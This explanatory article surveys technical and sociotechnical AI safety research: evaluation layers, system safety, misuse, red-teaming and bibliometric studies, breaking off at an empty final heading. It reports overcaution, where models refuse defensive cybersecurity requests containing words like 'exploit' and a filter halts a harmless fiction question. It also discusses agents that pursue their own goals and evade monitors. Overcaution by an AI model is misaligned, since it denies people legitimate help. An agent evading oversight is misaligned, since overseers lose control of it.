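# Technical and sociotechnical AI safety: robustness, interpretability, human oversight, red-teaming and deployment safeguards

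## Two strands of AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It has two strands. The technical strand covers the model or software: its training, its inputs and outputs, and its internal workings. The sociotechnical strand covers the model together with its users, its operators, and the organisations and institutions around them. Here, "model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means the model plus the software, interface, people and procedures in use.

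If a chatbot wrongly tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion and can wait until Monday, a technical researcher wants to know why the model produced that answer and how often it produces others like it. She might ask it thousands of medical questions, vary the wording, search the training data for gaps, retrain the model, or connect it to a medical reference library. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), a study of roughly this kind, compares models' answers to everyday health questions by medical specialty, question length, and whether the asker posed as a patient or a medical professional. Seven medical professionals then compared these answers with answers from models that could consult a medical curriculum.

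A sociotechnical researcher would first ask what the man typed and left out, whether he believed the answer, and whether he would otherwise have rung a doctor. The revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a trial by Bean and colleagues which suggests that better answers from the model do not settle these questions. The trial gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The three chatbots did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people using them did no better than a control group at deciding what to do next, and did worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Information was lost between person and model, and people had trouble using what the model suggested. The decisions were simulated, so the trial does not show what frightened people do with real symptoms. Still, a more accurate model might not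 have helped the participants much, because the models already had most of the accuracy the task needed.

### Where the word comes from

The term "socio-technical" came out of research on coal mining. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London started in 1946 as an offshoot of a psychoanalytic clinic, according to the trade publication Personnel Today, and one of its early jobs was to find out why new mining machinery was disappointing its buyers. Under the old method, small, stable teams worked their own short tunnels and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines needed many workers at once, and output was measured for the whole group, so the miners lost both their team and their reason to take pride in it. Discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains expected from the machinery.

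Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, tell this story mostly as one about efficiency, but it was also about safety. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, concluded that mechanised mining along a single long coal face had broken up the self-organising groups on which both safety and productivity depended. Their remedy was to design the machinery and the work group together, with neither subordinate to the other. Later Tavistock research, such as *Socio-Technical Approach* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, treated each production unit as a "socio-technical system" and traced the idea to the 1951 study. By 1981, when Trist published *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems*, the analysis covered three levels: the immediate work group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and society at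 large.

Management theorists took up the term "socio-technical", followed by researchers in human-computer interaction and then sociologists of science, who dropped the hyphen. One of the sociologists, Wiebe Bijker, used the approach to explain why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not, which depended a good deal on ideas about how women should travel. AI policymakers adopted the term late. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) relied on sociotechnical principles without defining the word. In January 2023 the US standards agency NIST's risk management framework described AI systems as inherently socio-technical, and a year later the British government wanted its new AI Safety Institute to help build "sociotechnical infrastructure". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft used the word to describe some of their research.

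In a May 2024 brief for Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, Chen and Metcalf complain that use of the word "sociotechnical" had spread faster than understanding of what it meant. Some official documents left it undefined, and others used it for any interaction between technology and society, which is accurate but tells readers almost nothing. Chen and Metcalf suspect that some technologists used it to treat difficult social problems as outside engineers' responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of what the Tavistock researchers intended. They use the word for a method of observing a technology and the society around it as one unit and explaining the outcome by the interplay between them. They reject its use as a synonym for "messy" or "ethical".

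The complaint is fair, though their own version of the method is less neutral than this definition. They want policymakers to begin with three questions, one of which is what power inequalities are at play, and that question already reflects a view about where problems tend to come from. The word "sociotechnical" is popular, but it has not always made it into law. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, a parliamentary proposal that standards should take account of "sociotechnical aspects" failed, and the final text refers to technical standards.

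### What each strand covers

The best-known early agenda for the technical strand is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot may knock over a vase because the shortest path runs through it (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can learn to stop looking (reward hacking). Its owner has no time to check every decision, so it has to behave well with little feedback (scalable oversight). That term now covers methods that help people supervise models on tasks they cannot easily check unaided. The robot should try new ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

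The agenda predates chatbots that give medical advice, and several of its problems are framed around an agent that learns by trial and reward, but its approach has lasted. Each problem is a property of the learning software, which a researcher can reproduce in a simulation and try to fix by changing the algorithm. In this framing, the robot's owner is mainly a scarce source of feedback.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, March 2025) contains fifteen proposals from the sociotechnical strand. It grew mostly out of conversations at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley between people who wanted groups with different worries about AI to work together. Seven proposals concern governance, including clearer liability law, support for whistleblowers inside AI companies, experiments on which forms of public deliberation produce lasting agreement, and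 a requirement that developers hear from a wide range of affected groups before releasing a powerful system. Five concern understanding AI systems, including the study of accidents in their social setting, and three concern social effects such as polarisation and manipulation. The selection partly depended on who took part, since Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that had little support among the participants or that nobody was available to discuss in depth.

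Several of the fifteen proposals could also appear on a list of technical research. One is an architecture that treats every AI component as untrustworthy. One tool helps people write down the requirements for a good solution, another proposes solutions, and a third generates a proof that the solution meets the requirements. Another proposal is to evaluate the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. In the paper's framing, these proposals are sociotechnical because they consider who writes the specification and whose preferences the training data contain. The topic of a piece of research is therefore a poor guide to which strand it belongs to, and it is safer to ask what the researcher observed.

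Chen and Metcalf retell a hospital case that shows what researchers can learn by watching a tool in use. Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool that helps clinicians catch sepsis, which is deadly and hard to diagnose. The designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians, but researchers who observed the tool in use found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with it and interpreting its outputs for patient care. They also had to repair the routines it disrupted. Measuring the tool's accuracy could not have revealed this work, and without those repairs that accuracy would have been much less useful.

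### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, explains how the two strands fit together. Its central idea comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system. The paper sorts evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, such as training data, outputs and filters. The human interaction layer covers how people use the model, so evaluations at this layer always need human participants. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

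Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, researchers test whether the model produces false statements. They compare its output with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or they use a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it picked up from human writing. Falsehood alone is a weak proxy for harm, because a fake video of a cat scuba diving misleads nobody, while a genuine photograph with a false caption may mislead many people.

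At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe the content by running experiments on deception and persuasion. The results can cast doubt on a remedy that seemed sensible on technical grounds. For example, some studies of online news suggest that when a platform labels certain items as fake, readers find the unlabelled items more believable. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether labels on AI-generated content have the same effect.

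At the systemic layer, researchers ask about trust in the media and the amount of synthetic material in circulation. The answers depend on factors outside the model, such as whether a country has fact-checkers whom people listen to. This evidence is the hardest to get because the effects take time to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes, and measurements made after release come too late to guide the design. Forecasts can be made earlier, but they rest on many debatable choices.

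A single event can involve all three. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. A capability test would have shown that the model could produce a realistic image, but the harm also depended on editors publishing in a hurry and traders reacting to the news.

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the boundaries between them are blurred. Even the capability layer involves people indirectly, because the opinions of the workers who label training data influence the model. The layers resemble Trist's three levels, but his smallest unit was a group of miners with their equipment, whereas the smallest unit in the 2023 framework is the technical system alone. The technical strand roughly corresponds to studying that system in isolation. The sociotechnical strand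 works mostly on the upper two layers, although Weidinger and colleagues use "sociotechnical" for all the layers because they think a capability result means little without context.

The main topics of safety research spread over the layers unevenly.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses inputs to make it fail. It belongs to the capability layer because testing it requires only a model and an attacker, which can be another program.

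Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs. By the same test, interpretability starts on the capability layer, but Curtis and colleagues argue that it cannot be confined to that layer. A developer may use these methods to check, for example, whether a model relies on a person's race. Once the purpose is to help people predict or steer a model, the researcher has to find out whether they can do so. One measure the paper recommends is simulatability, or how well a person can predict what the model will do when its input changes.

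Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system with the ability to question, override or stop it. It belongs on the human interaction layer because it cannot be measured without studying the people who do it. It also involves the systemic layer when it depends on an institution, such as whether a hospital gives its nurses the time and authority to overrule a machine.

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can find and fix the faults. It is a form of adversarial testing, which Weidinger and colleagues note can fall on two layers of evaluation, capability and human interaction. Recording which attacks work provides evidence about capability, while recording how much trouble the tester had provides evidence about human interaction, because it shows how difficult a malicious user would find the system to misuse.

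A deployment safeguard is a protection around a released model, such as a filter, an access rule, a monitor or an account ban. Weidinger and colleagues place filters at the capability layer, and note that some filters remove a disproportionate share of content from particular groups. Access rules and bans involve users and staff, so a test of the software covers only part of them. Filters also depend on human labour. Chen and Metcalf recount that when OpenAI built a filter for the language model GPT-3, it hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. A test of the filter's accuracy would not show that these workers had to read the material so that users would be spared it.

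### Safety and ethics, future and present

People often confuse the technical–sociotechnical distinction with two others, grouping technical research with safety and the future, and sociotechnical research with ethics and the present. One of these other distinctions is between research communities. Curtis and colleagues describe "AI Ethics" as the tradition of research on fairness, privacy, transparency and responsibility in algorithms already in use, and trace "AI Safety" back about thirty years to worries about machines more capable than people and a loss of human control. The other distinction is between present and future harms.

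Actual research does not divide neatly into technical work on future harms and ethical work on present ones. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) compares the main concerns of researchers in three fields. Those in AI safety worried about extinction in the long term, and those in fair machine learning about inequity in systems already in use. Those in human-in-the-loop autonomy, which deals with robots and automated vehicles among people, worried about both immediate and longer-term accidents. Fair machine learning is the clearest counterexample to the division, because it addresses a present ethical problem but much of the work is technical. Researchers adjust the data, the model's parameters or its outputs until the results satisfy a mathematical criterion, such as equal error rates across groups. Meanwhile, some AI safety researchers were writing about arms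 races between developers, a future harm that no change to a single model would remove.

Weidinger and colleagues also sketch how to evaluate dangerous biological information, a standard concern of the safety community, at every layer. An evaluator can assess whether a model will output the information, how hard it is for a malicious user to apply it (or how easily a careless laboratory worker follows it by mistake), and how a new biological hazard might spread.

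The confusion has some basis. In 2021, Andrus and colleagues found that fairness researchers were more willing than the other two groups to engage with criticism from social scientists, and judged that safety researchers' social inquiry rarely went beyond catastrophic risk. But in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) warned against taking the fields' names too seriously, because all three fields agreed that AI systems should be both safe and fair and differed over what those words require of a design. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues thought that generative AI was pushing the ethics and safety communities together, because the risks they studied increasingly came from the same technology on the same time-scale.

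The kind of evidence matters to the dispute between the strands. Testing a model alone cannot detect a harm that begins when a patient misreads a correct answer, but engineers can rarely learn from a trial with patients what to change inside the model.

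## Arguments over whether safety belongs to the model or the system

Some critics of the technical strand fault its tests and also think a model should not be called "safe" at all, because a model causes harm only when somebody uses it, and the harm depends on who uses it and for what. The idea comes from the discipline of system safety, mostly from Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, who has written about accidents involving software since the 1990s.

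### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson's argument begins with losses, the outcomes that people want a system never to produce, such as a death or a wrongly denied treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Engineers mostly check parts one at a time against a specification, which describes how the part should behave under conditions that its writers foresaw. Parts that all meet their specifications can still put the system into a hazardous state through their interactions with one another and with the people running them. So a check of any single part, however strict, cannot establish that losses will not happen. A model is one such part, so this applies to models that are accurate, robust, or "aligned" (behaving as their developers intended).

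Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this argument to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts published the week before. The review defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter. This definition of a system leaves out the user, and Dobbe fears that it also leads readers away from remedies that involve people, such as training requirements, working procedures or a ban on some uses.

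He argues that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather models in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. The weather example is more useful to engineers because it implies that a mediocre model may be good enough if people design the surrounding system well.

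In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) look for the same pattern in past disasters. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart.) When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

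One of their AI cases is a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest people and used health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $6,000, and the programme takes everyone above $8,000. Even if the model predicted both costs exactly, the programme would admit only the first patient, so better cost predictions would not help.

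The case supports the critics on diagnosis. A test of how well the model predicted costs would have missed the fault, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Noticing that required knowing who gets to see a doctor in America. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers missed the bias even though they were worried about it. The case gives the critics less support on repair, because a fault that only shows up in the system can still be easiest to fix by changing one component. One obvious remedy here is to retrain the model on a direct measure of illness.

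### Misuse and missing context

Unlike the Boeing crashes, misuse involves someone who intends the harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base a separate argument about misuse on how little a model receives besides the request itself. The same request can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and an attacker can leave the purpose out. A model that gets identical text from an attacker and an honest user has to treat them alike, so it either helps the attacker or refuses the honest user. Making the model truthful does not solve this problem. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame himself, and research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did.

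They conclude that most defences against misuse should sit where attackers use a model's output. They also want anyone deciding whether to release a model to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and ordinary tools already allow. They judged that the marginal risk of openly released models was small for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024 and cannot be assumed to hold for stronger models.

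Their other proposals concern red-teaming. They want testers to find out what new things a skilled attacker can do with a model, so that defenders get some warning, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because developers have a reason not to look for such dangers. A developer who proves that its own model can run a cyberattack, and has no way to prevent it, must then admit to releasing the model knowingly.

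The essay's claim is weaker than its title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whoever asks for them, and for memorised copyrighted text. They originally made a third exception for sexual images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They agreed in a footnote, and added that a developer might still reasonably block all nudity, because that would restrict users much less than blocking all email. This is a substantial concession, because it means a model can refuse harmful requests if developers are willing to block some legitimate ones too.

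Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied within two months in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thought the essay made important points and some mistaken ones. He wrote that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. Finding the right place takes skill, he argued, and blanket statements against either do not help. O'Keefe is answering a slightly different question, because the essay is about what safety is a property of and he is concerned with where to put the effort. Even if safety depends on the whole system, work on the model can still be worthwhile, just as good brakes are worth having although a car's safety also depends on its driver and the weather.

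Suppose a model cannot tell malicious users from honest ones when they send the same request. Let p be the share of senders who are malicious, H the extra harm from answering one of them, and B the benefit to one honest user. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B. If one sender in a thousand is malicious, refusing is better only when H is more than 999 times B. This comparison does not require knowing any sender's intentions, but the developer needs some idea of p, H and B, which differ enormously between requests.

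### A phishing email and a biological weapon

A user might ask a model to write a message telling a colleague that a deadline has moved and asking her to open the attached file. Office workers send such messages all day. If this one is a phishing email, the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. Here p is small, and H is modest because a fraudster could write the message himself, though more slowly. A rule strict enough to stop him would also block ordinary office requests. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses are much better placed to stop the attack because they can examine the attachment and the link, so this case strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

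*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers get the missing context from checks on the user, such as proof of an institutional affiliation or the identity checks that banks perform. An affiliation is harder to fake than a story told in the conversation. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, found that a model was 2.72 times more likely to refuse requests for help with defensive cybersecurity work when they contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the user had explained that she was defending a network. Scale Labs calls this a bias, and it hurts defenders. But an attacker can type the same explanation, so a model that relied on it would be easy to fool.

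Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about biological weapons as about the email. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. Because most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary biology questions, they say, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping him.

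That argument is persuasive for ordinary questions, but less so for a request for detailed help in making a known pathogen more contagious. Few people have an honest reason to ask a chatbot for this, those who do can usually ask a colleague, and H could be many thousands of deaths, so refusal is worthwhile even if p is very small. Controls on laboratories and materials exist, but unlike spam filters, they may get only one chance to work. O'Keefe's position fits this case better, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it by the reasoning in their footnote on nudity.

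Developers also have options besides training a model to either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training at OpenAI based on whether the answer is safe rather than on the asker's intent, on the grounds that a model can often discuss a sensitive subject safely at a high level. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tests how models respond to biology questions at graded levels of risk, found that a model can become safer without refusing too many harmless requests. Both papers weaken the claim that a model must help with all of bioengineering or none of it. Neither solves the problem of a patient attacker who puts a plan together from harmless-looking questions.

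Developers use several layers of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists refusal training and input and output monitoring among the general safeguards in existing safety frameworks. However, a filter outside the model does not necessarily have more context than the model. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Kaj Sotala reported that the chatbot Claude stopped mid-sentence after he asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that the genetically engineered cat-people in his setting had triggered a biology filter.

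### Whose losses count

A system safety analysis must start from a list of losses to prevent, and engineering does not supply that list. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for the critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. At the time, AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

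No experiment on a model can answer the question in Kroll and colleagues' title. An insurer who counts overspending as the loss and a patient who counts missed treatment can agree on the facts about a cost-predicting model and still reach opposite verdicts on it. Kroll and colleagues therefore want democratic discussion of such definitions. The word "only" is stronger than their argument supports, however, because technical work may still reduce the losses people have chosen to count, even though it cannot decide which losses count.

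A related dispute is over which research counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject the view that the field is about catastrophes from future systems because it would exclude much of what safety researchers do, including most experiments on robustness or interpretability, which use existing models and have no special connection with catastrophe. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power. Narrow definitions also separate harms that share a cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their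 training text contained.

The practical argument is that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks all projects purely by expected reduction in harm than if it rules some out beforehand. This is true almost by definition, but it depends on someone being able to do the ranking. Funders who cannot compare a study of hiring bias with a study of deceptive agents might do better with a separate budget for each. It is easier to defend the recommendation that companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, since both may be working on the same fault.

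Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition still places questions of power and legitimacy mostly outside AI safety, along with work that disputes whether some outcome is a harm at all. A reader who accepts it can therefore conclude that Lazar and Nelson's question belongs largely to politics. Kroll and colleagues would narrow the field differently, concentrating it on harms that now fall on marginalised people. They reject questions about hypothetical future inventions when these draw attention away from real systems.

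### The case for working on the model

*Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). American car makers preferred to talk about driver education, law enforcement and better roads. Nader wanted them to change the car, for instance to protect people in the "second collision", when they hit the inside of the vehicle. Kroll and colleagues rightly treat this story as a lesson in thinking about whole systems. It also supports the case for technical work, because the manufacturers used the wider system as an excuse while their cars needed seat belts.

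Some AI failures start in the model. If a model learns something dangerous or false in training, every product built on it can inherit the fault, and fixing the model can fix them all. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice.

Openly released weights strengthen the case for building safety into the model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model or run it without the developer's filters, monitors and account bans. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), open models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. It proposes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the safeguard comes with the weights. SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in a handful of closed models, and notes that they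 offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free to download. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defences at the point of attack work against open and closed models alike. That is true for email, but protection against a pathogen depends on how good those defences are.

The most far-reaching argument concerns agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a 2020 passage quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the safety researcher Richard Ngo warned that AIs will eventually surpass people at the kinds of tasks people use to keep control. Safeguards outside the model depend on people doing such tasks, including designing monitors, reading logs and noticing when something is wrong.

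System safety is less prepared for an agent that pursues its own goal and evades its monitor than for most other hazards. Kroll and colleagues state that system safety analysts generally presume the people running a system act in good faith and do their best with the information they have. Such an agent violates that presumption, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous agents. Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is much less novel than its developers believe, and that talk of risk "from AI" distracts from how accidents really happen. Their reply is a good reason to study accidents, but it doesn't establish what a capable agent will do, which is a question for both experiments and accident investigators.

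### From critique to engineering

A developer who accepts the system-safety argument may still not know what to build. The most developed answer is Leveson's method, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy that includes managers and regulators, marks which parts can act on which others and what feedback comes back, and looks for paths to a hazard. The best remedy is a redesign that removes the hazard, and the next best is a control that returns the system to a normal state. For the patient-selection model, the analyst might find that nobody reports back on the health of the patients it passed over.

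Engineers have used STAMP in various other fields, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that its value for AI is an open question. AI software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, so the method may need changes. Translating social harms into engineering terms could leave out what people cared about. The more detailed the analysis, the more likely someone is to wrongly assume that a system that passes it is safe.

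Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, give an idea of how much work remains. They reviewed standards, textbooks and papers on risk and found no formula with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. The classical definition treats risk as a set of triples, each containing an accident scenario s, its likelihood f and its consequences c. They put a new factor, "socio-technical alignment" or STA, in front:

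R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA runs from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 indicates a good fit, which lowers the risk, and a value above 1 indicates a bad fit, which raises it. STA depends on how open the developers are about what the AI does and its limits, the operators' competence and trust, and the organisation's safety culture and training.

Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a liquid-hydrogen refuelling system in which an AI predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds and warns the control room. Adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data makes missed warnings rarer, and the classical formula reflects this benefit. Only the new formula, however, has an explicit term for whether the operators believe the warnings. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify how to combine its three estimates, since their × stands for "interaction" and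 not ordinary multiplication. Their comparison of designs is also only qualitative, so an engineer could not yet use the formula to decide between a week of operator training and a second sensor.

Kroll and colleagues describe a more encouraging precedent from the software industry. Site reliability engineers at large internet platforms get management to agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure the company will tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override this rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and triggers a formal review. An organisational safeguard can therefore include a numerical limit and still work. It helps that a company loses money when its service goes down. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside, for example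 through regulation.

Dobbe gives the most concrete advice. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that for many safety-critical purposes the logical choice is a simpler model that engineers can analyse, or something other than a model. A hospital can follow this advice when it buys software, but it is less useful for a general chatbot that patients already consult at home.

### What argument can settle

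Critics of treating safety as a property of the model can establish two points by reasoning alone. A system isn't necessarily safe because one part of it meets its specification, and no safeguard can distinguish between two requests that reach it with the same text and context. Neither point shows that work on models is futile, or how much harm that work would prevent compared with spending the same money on email scanners or hospital procedures.

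Settling those matters requires measuring how many dangerous requests look harmless, how much a model adds to what an amateur can do with a search engine, whether knowledge that developers filtered out stays out after retraining, and how often impostors pass an identity check. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour monitoring, found no reliable evidence of how well it was working, because developers disclosed so little. The system-safety side needs more evidence too. Kroll and colleagues say that research has hardly examined whether documenting AI systems, one of the most popular governance practices, improves safety. They also say that every study of this kind is difficult because a year without accidents does not prove that anything worked, even though an accident proves that something failed.

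## Counts of published research

Bibliometric studies, which count papers and the links between them, give a rough idea of how much research there is in each strand and how often the two are linked. Recent studies mostly compare safety with ethics, or research on models before release with research on them afterwards. Neither comparison matches the technical–sociotechnical distinction, so the results are only indirect evidence about the two strands.

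### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. The similar totals are poor evidence of the two fields' relative sizes, because two conferences devoted to ethics supplied 1,349 of the papers and the sample leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

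The keywords are also crude. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "transparency" is on the ethics list. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords identified 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but they also included many papers that did not belong (error rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics). The language model removed many of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined whether a paper was classed as safety or ethics.

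The main result concerns homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho work on safety, and each has written a paper with each of the others, which makes three links. Dia, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Dia has written with Eli, and Eli with Fay, which adds two links. Cho and Dia have also written together, which adds a sixth. Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 83%. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67%). If they had all chosen co-authors at random, the expected homophily would be 40%, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs are in the same field.

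Roytburg and Miller's real network has almost the same proportions as this invented one. Overall, 83.1% of links stayed within a field, and the figures were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They compared the network with versions in which they shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the links at random, and found that chance did not explain the result.

Roytburg and Miller's way of labelling authors probably inflates the 83.1% figure, though. An author's label depends on the papers they have written, so Cho and Dia's joint paper counts towards both their labels. If it is a safety paper, Dia is no longer a pure ethics author. Under this rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together. The network does contain cross-field links, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned mixed authors, who make up 51% of its 4,564 people, to whichever field they leaned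 towards. In that case, the 83.1% measures how often co-authors lean the same way, which writing a paper together makes more likely. Shuffling the labels cannot correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

A second network avoids the problem by labelling each paper from its own keywords and linking papers that share an author. In this network, 71.2% of links stayed within a field, compared with roughly half expected by chance. This is better evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, though it suggests they are less separated than the headline number implies.

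The evidence on distance is weaker still. In the co-author network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so most of that dependence comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, whatever their field.

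### Whether papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship misses some of the contact between fields, because researchers can learn from people they never write with. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers discuss. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The safety papers come from an earlier collection of mostly peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

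A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement (how substantively it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high and lower scores as low, which gives four possible combinations, or modes. Nineteen papers were excluded because their full text was not online.

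| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, for instance by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that deployed systems often lack. In compartmentalised coexistence, each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other without addressing its arguments. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements and looking for problems to work on jointly. Disengagement covers the remaining 95.4% of papers.

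Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about image classifiers that fail on blurry photographs may have no reason to bring up hiring discrimination. The category also includes papers that cite the other field in passing. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at all, so the share that never mention it is lower than 95.4%, though still a majority.

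The split among the three rare modes is much less certain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where convinced, so the later figures are not an independent check. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but that comparison is based on 26 papers against 6.

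### Problems that both fields study

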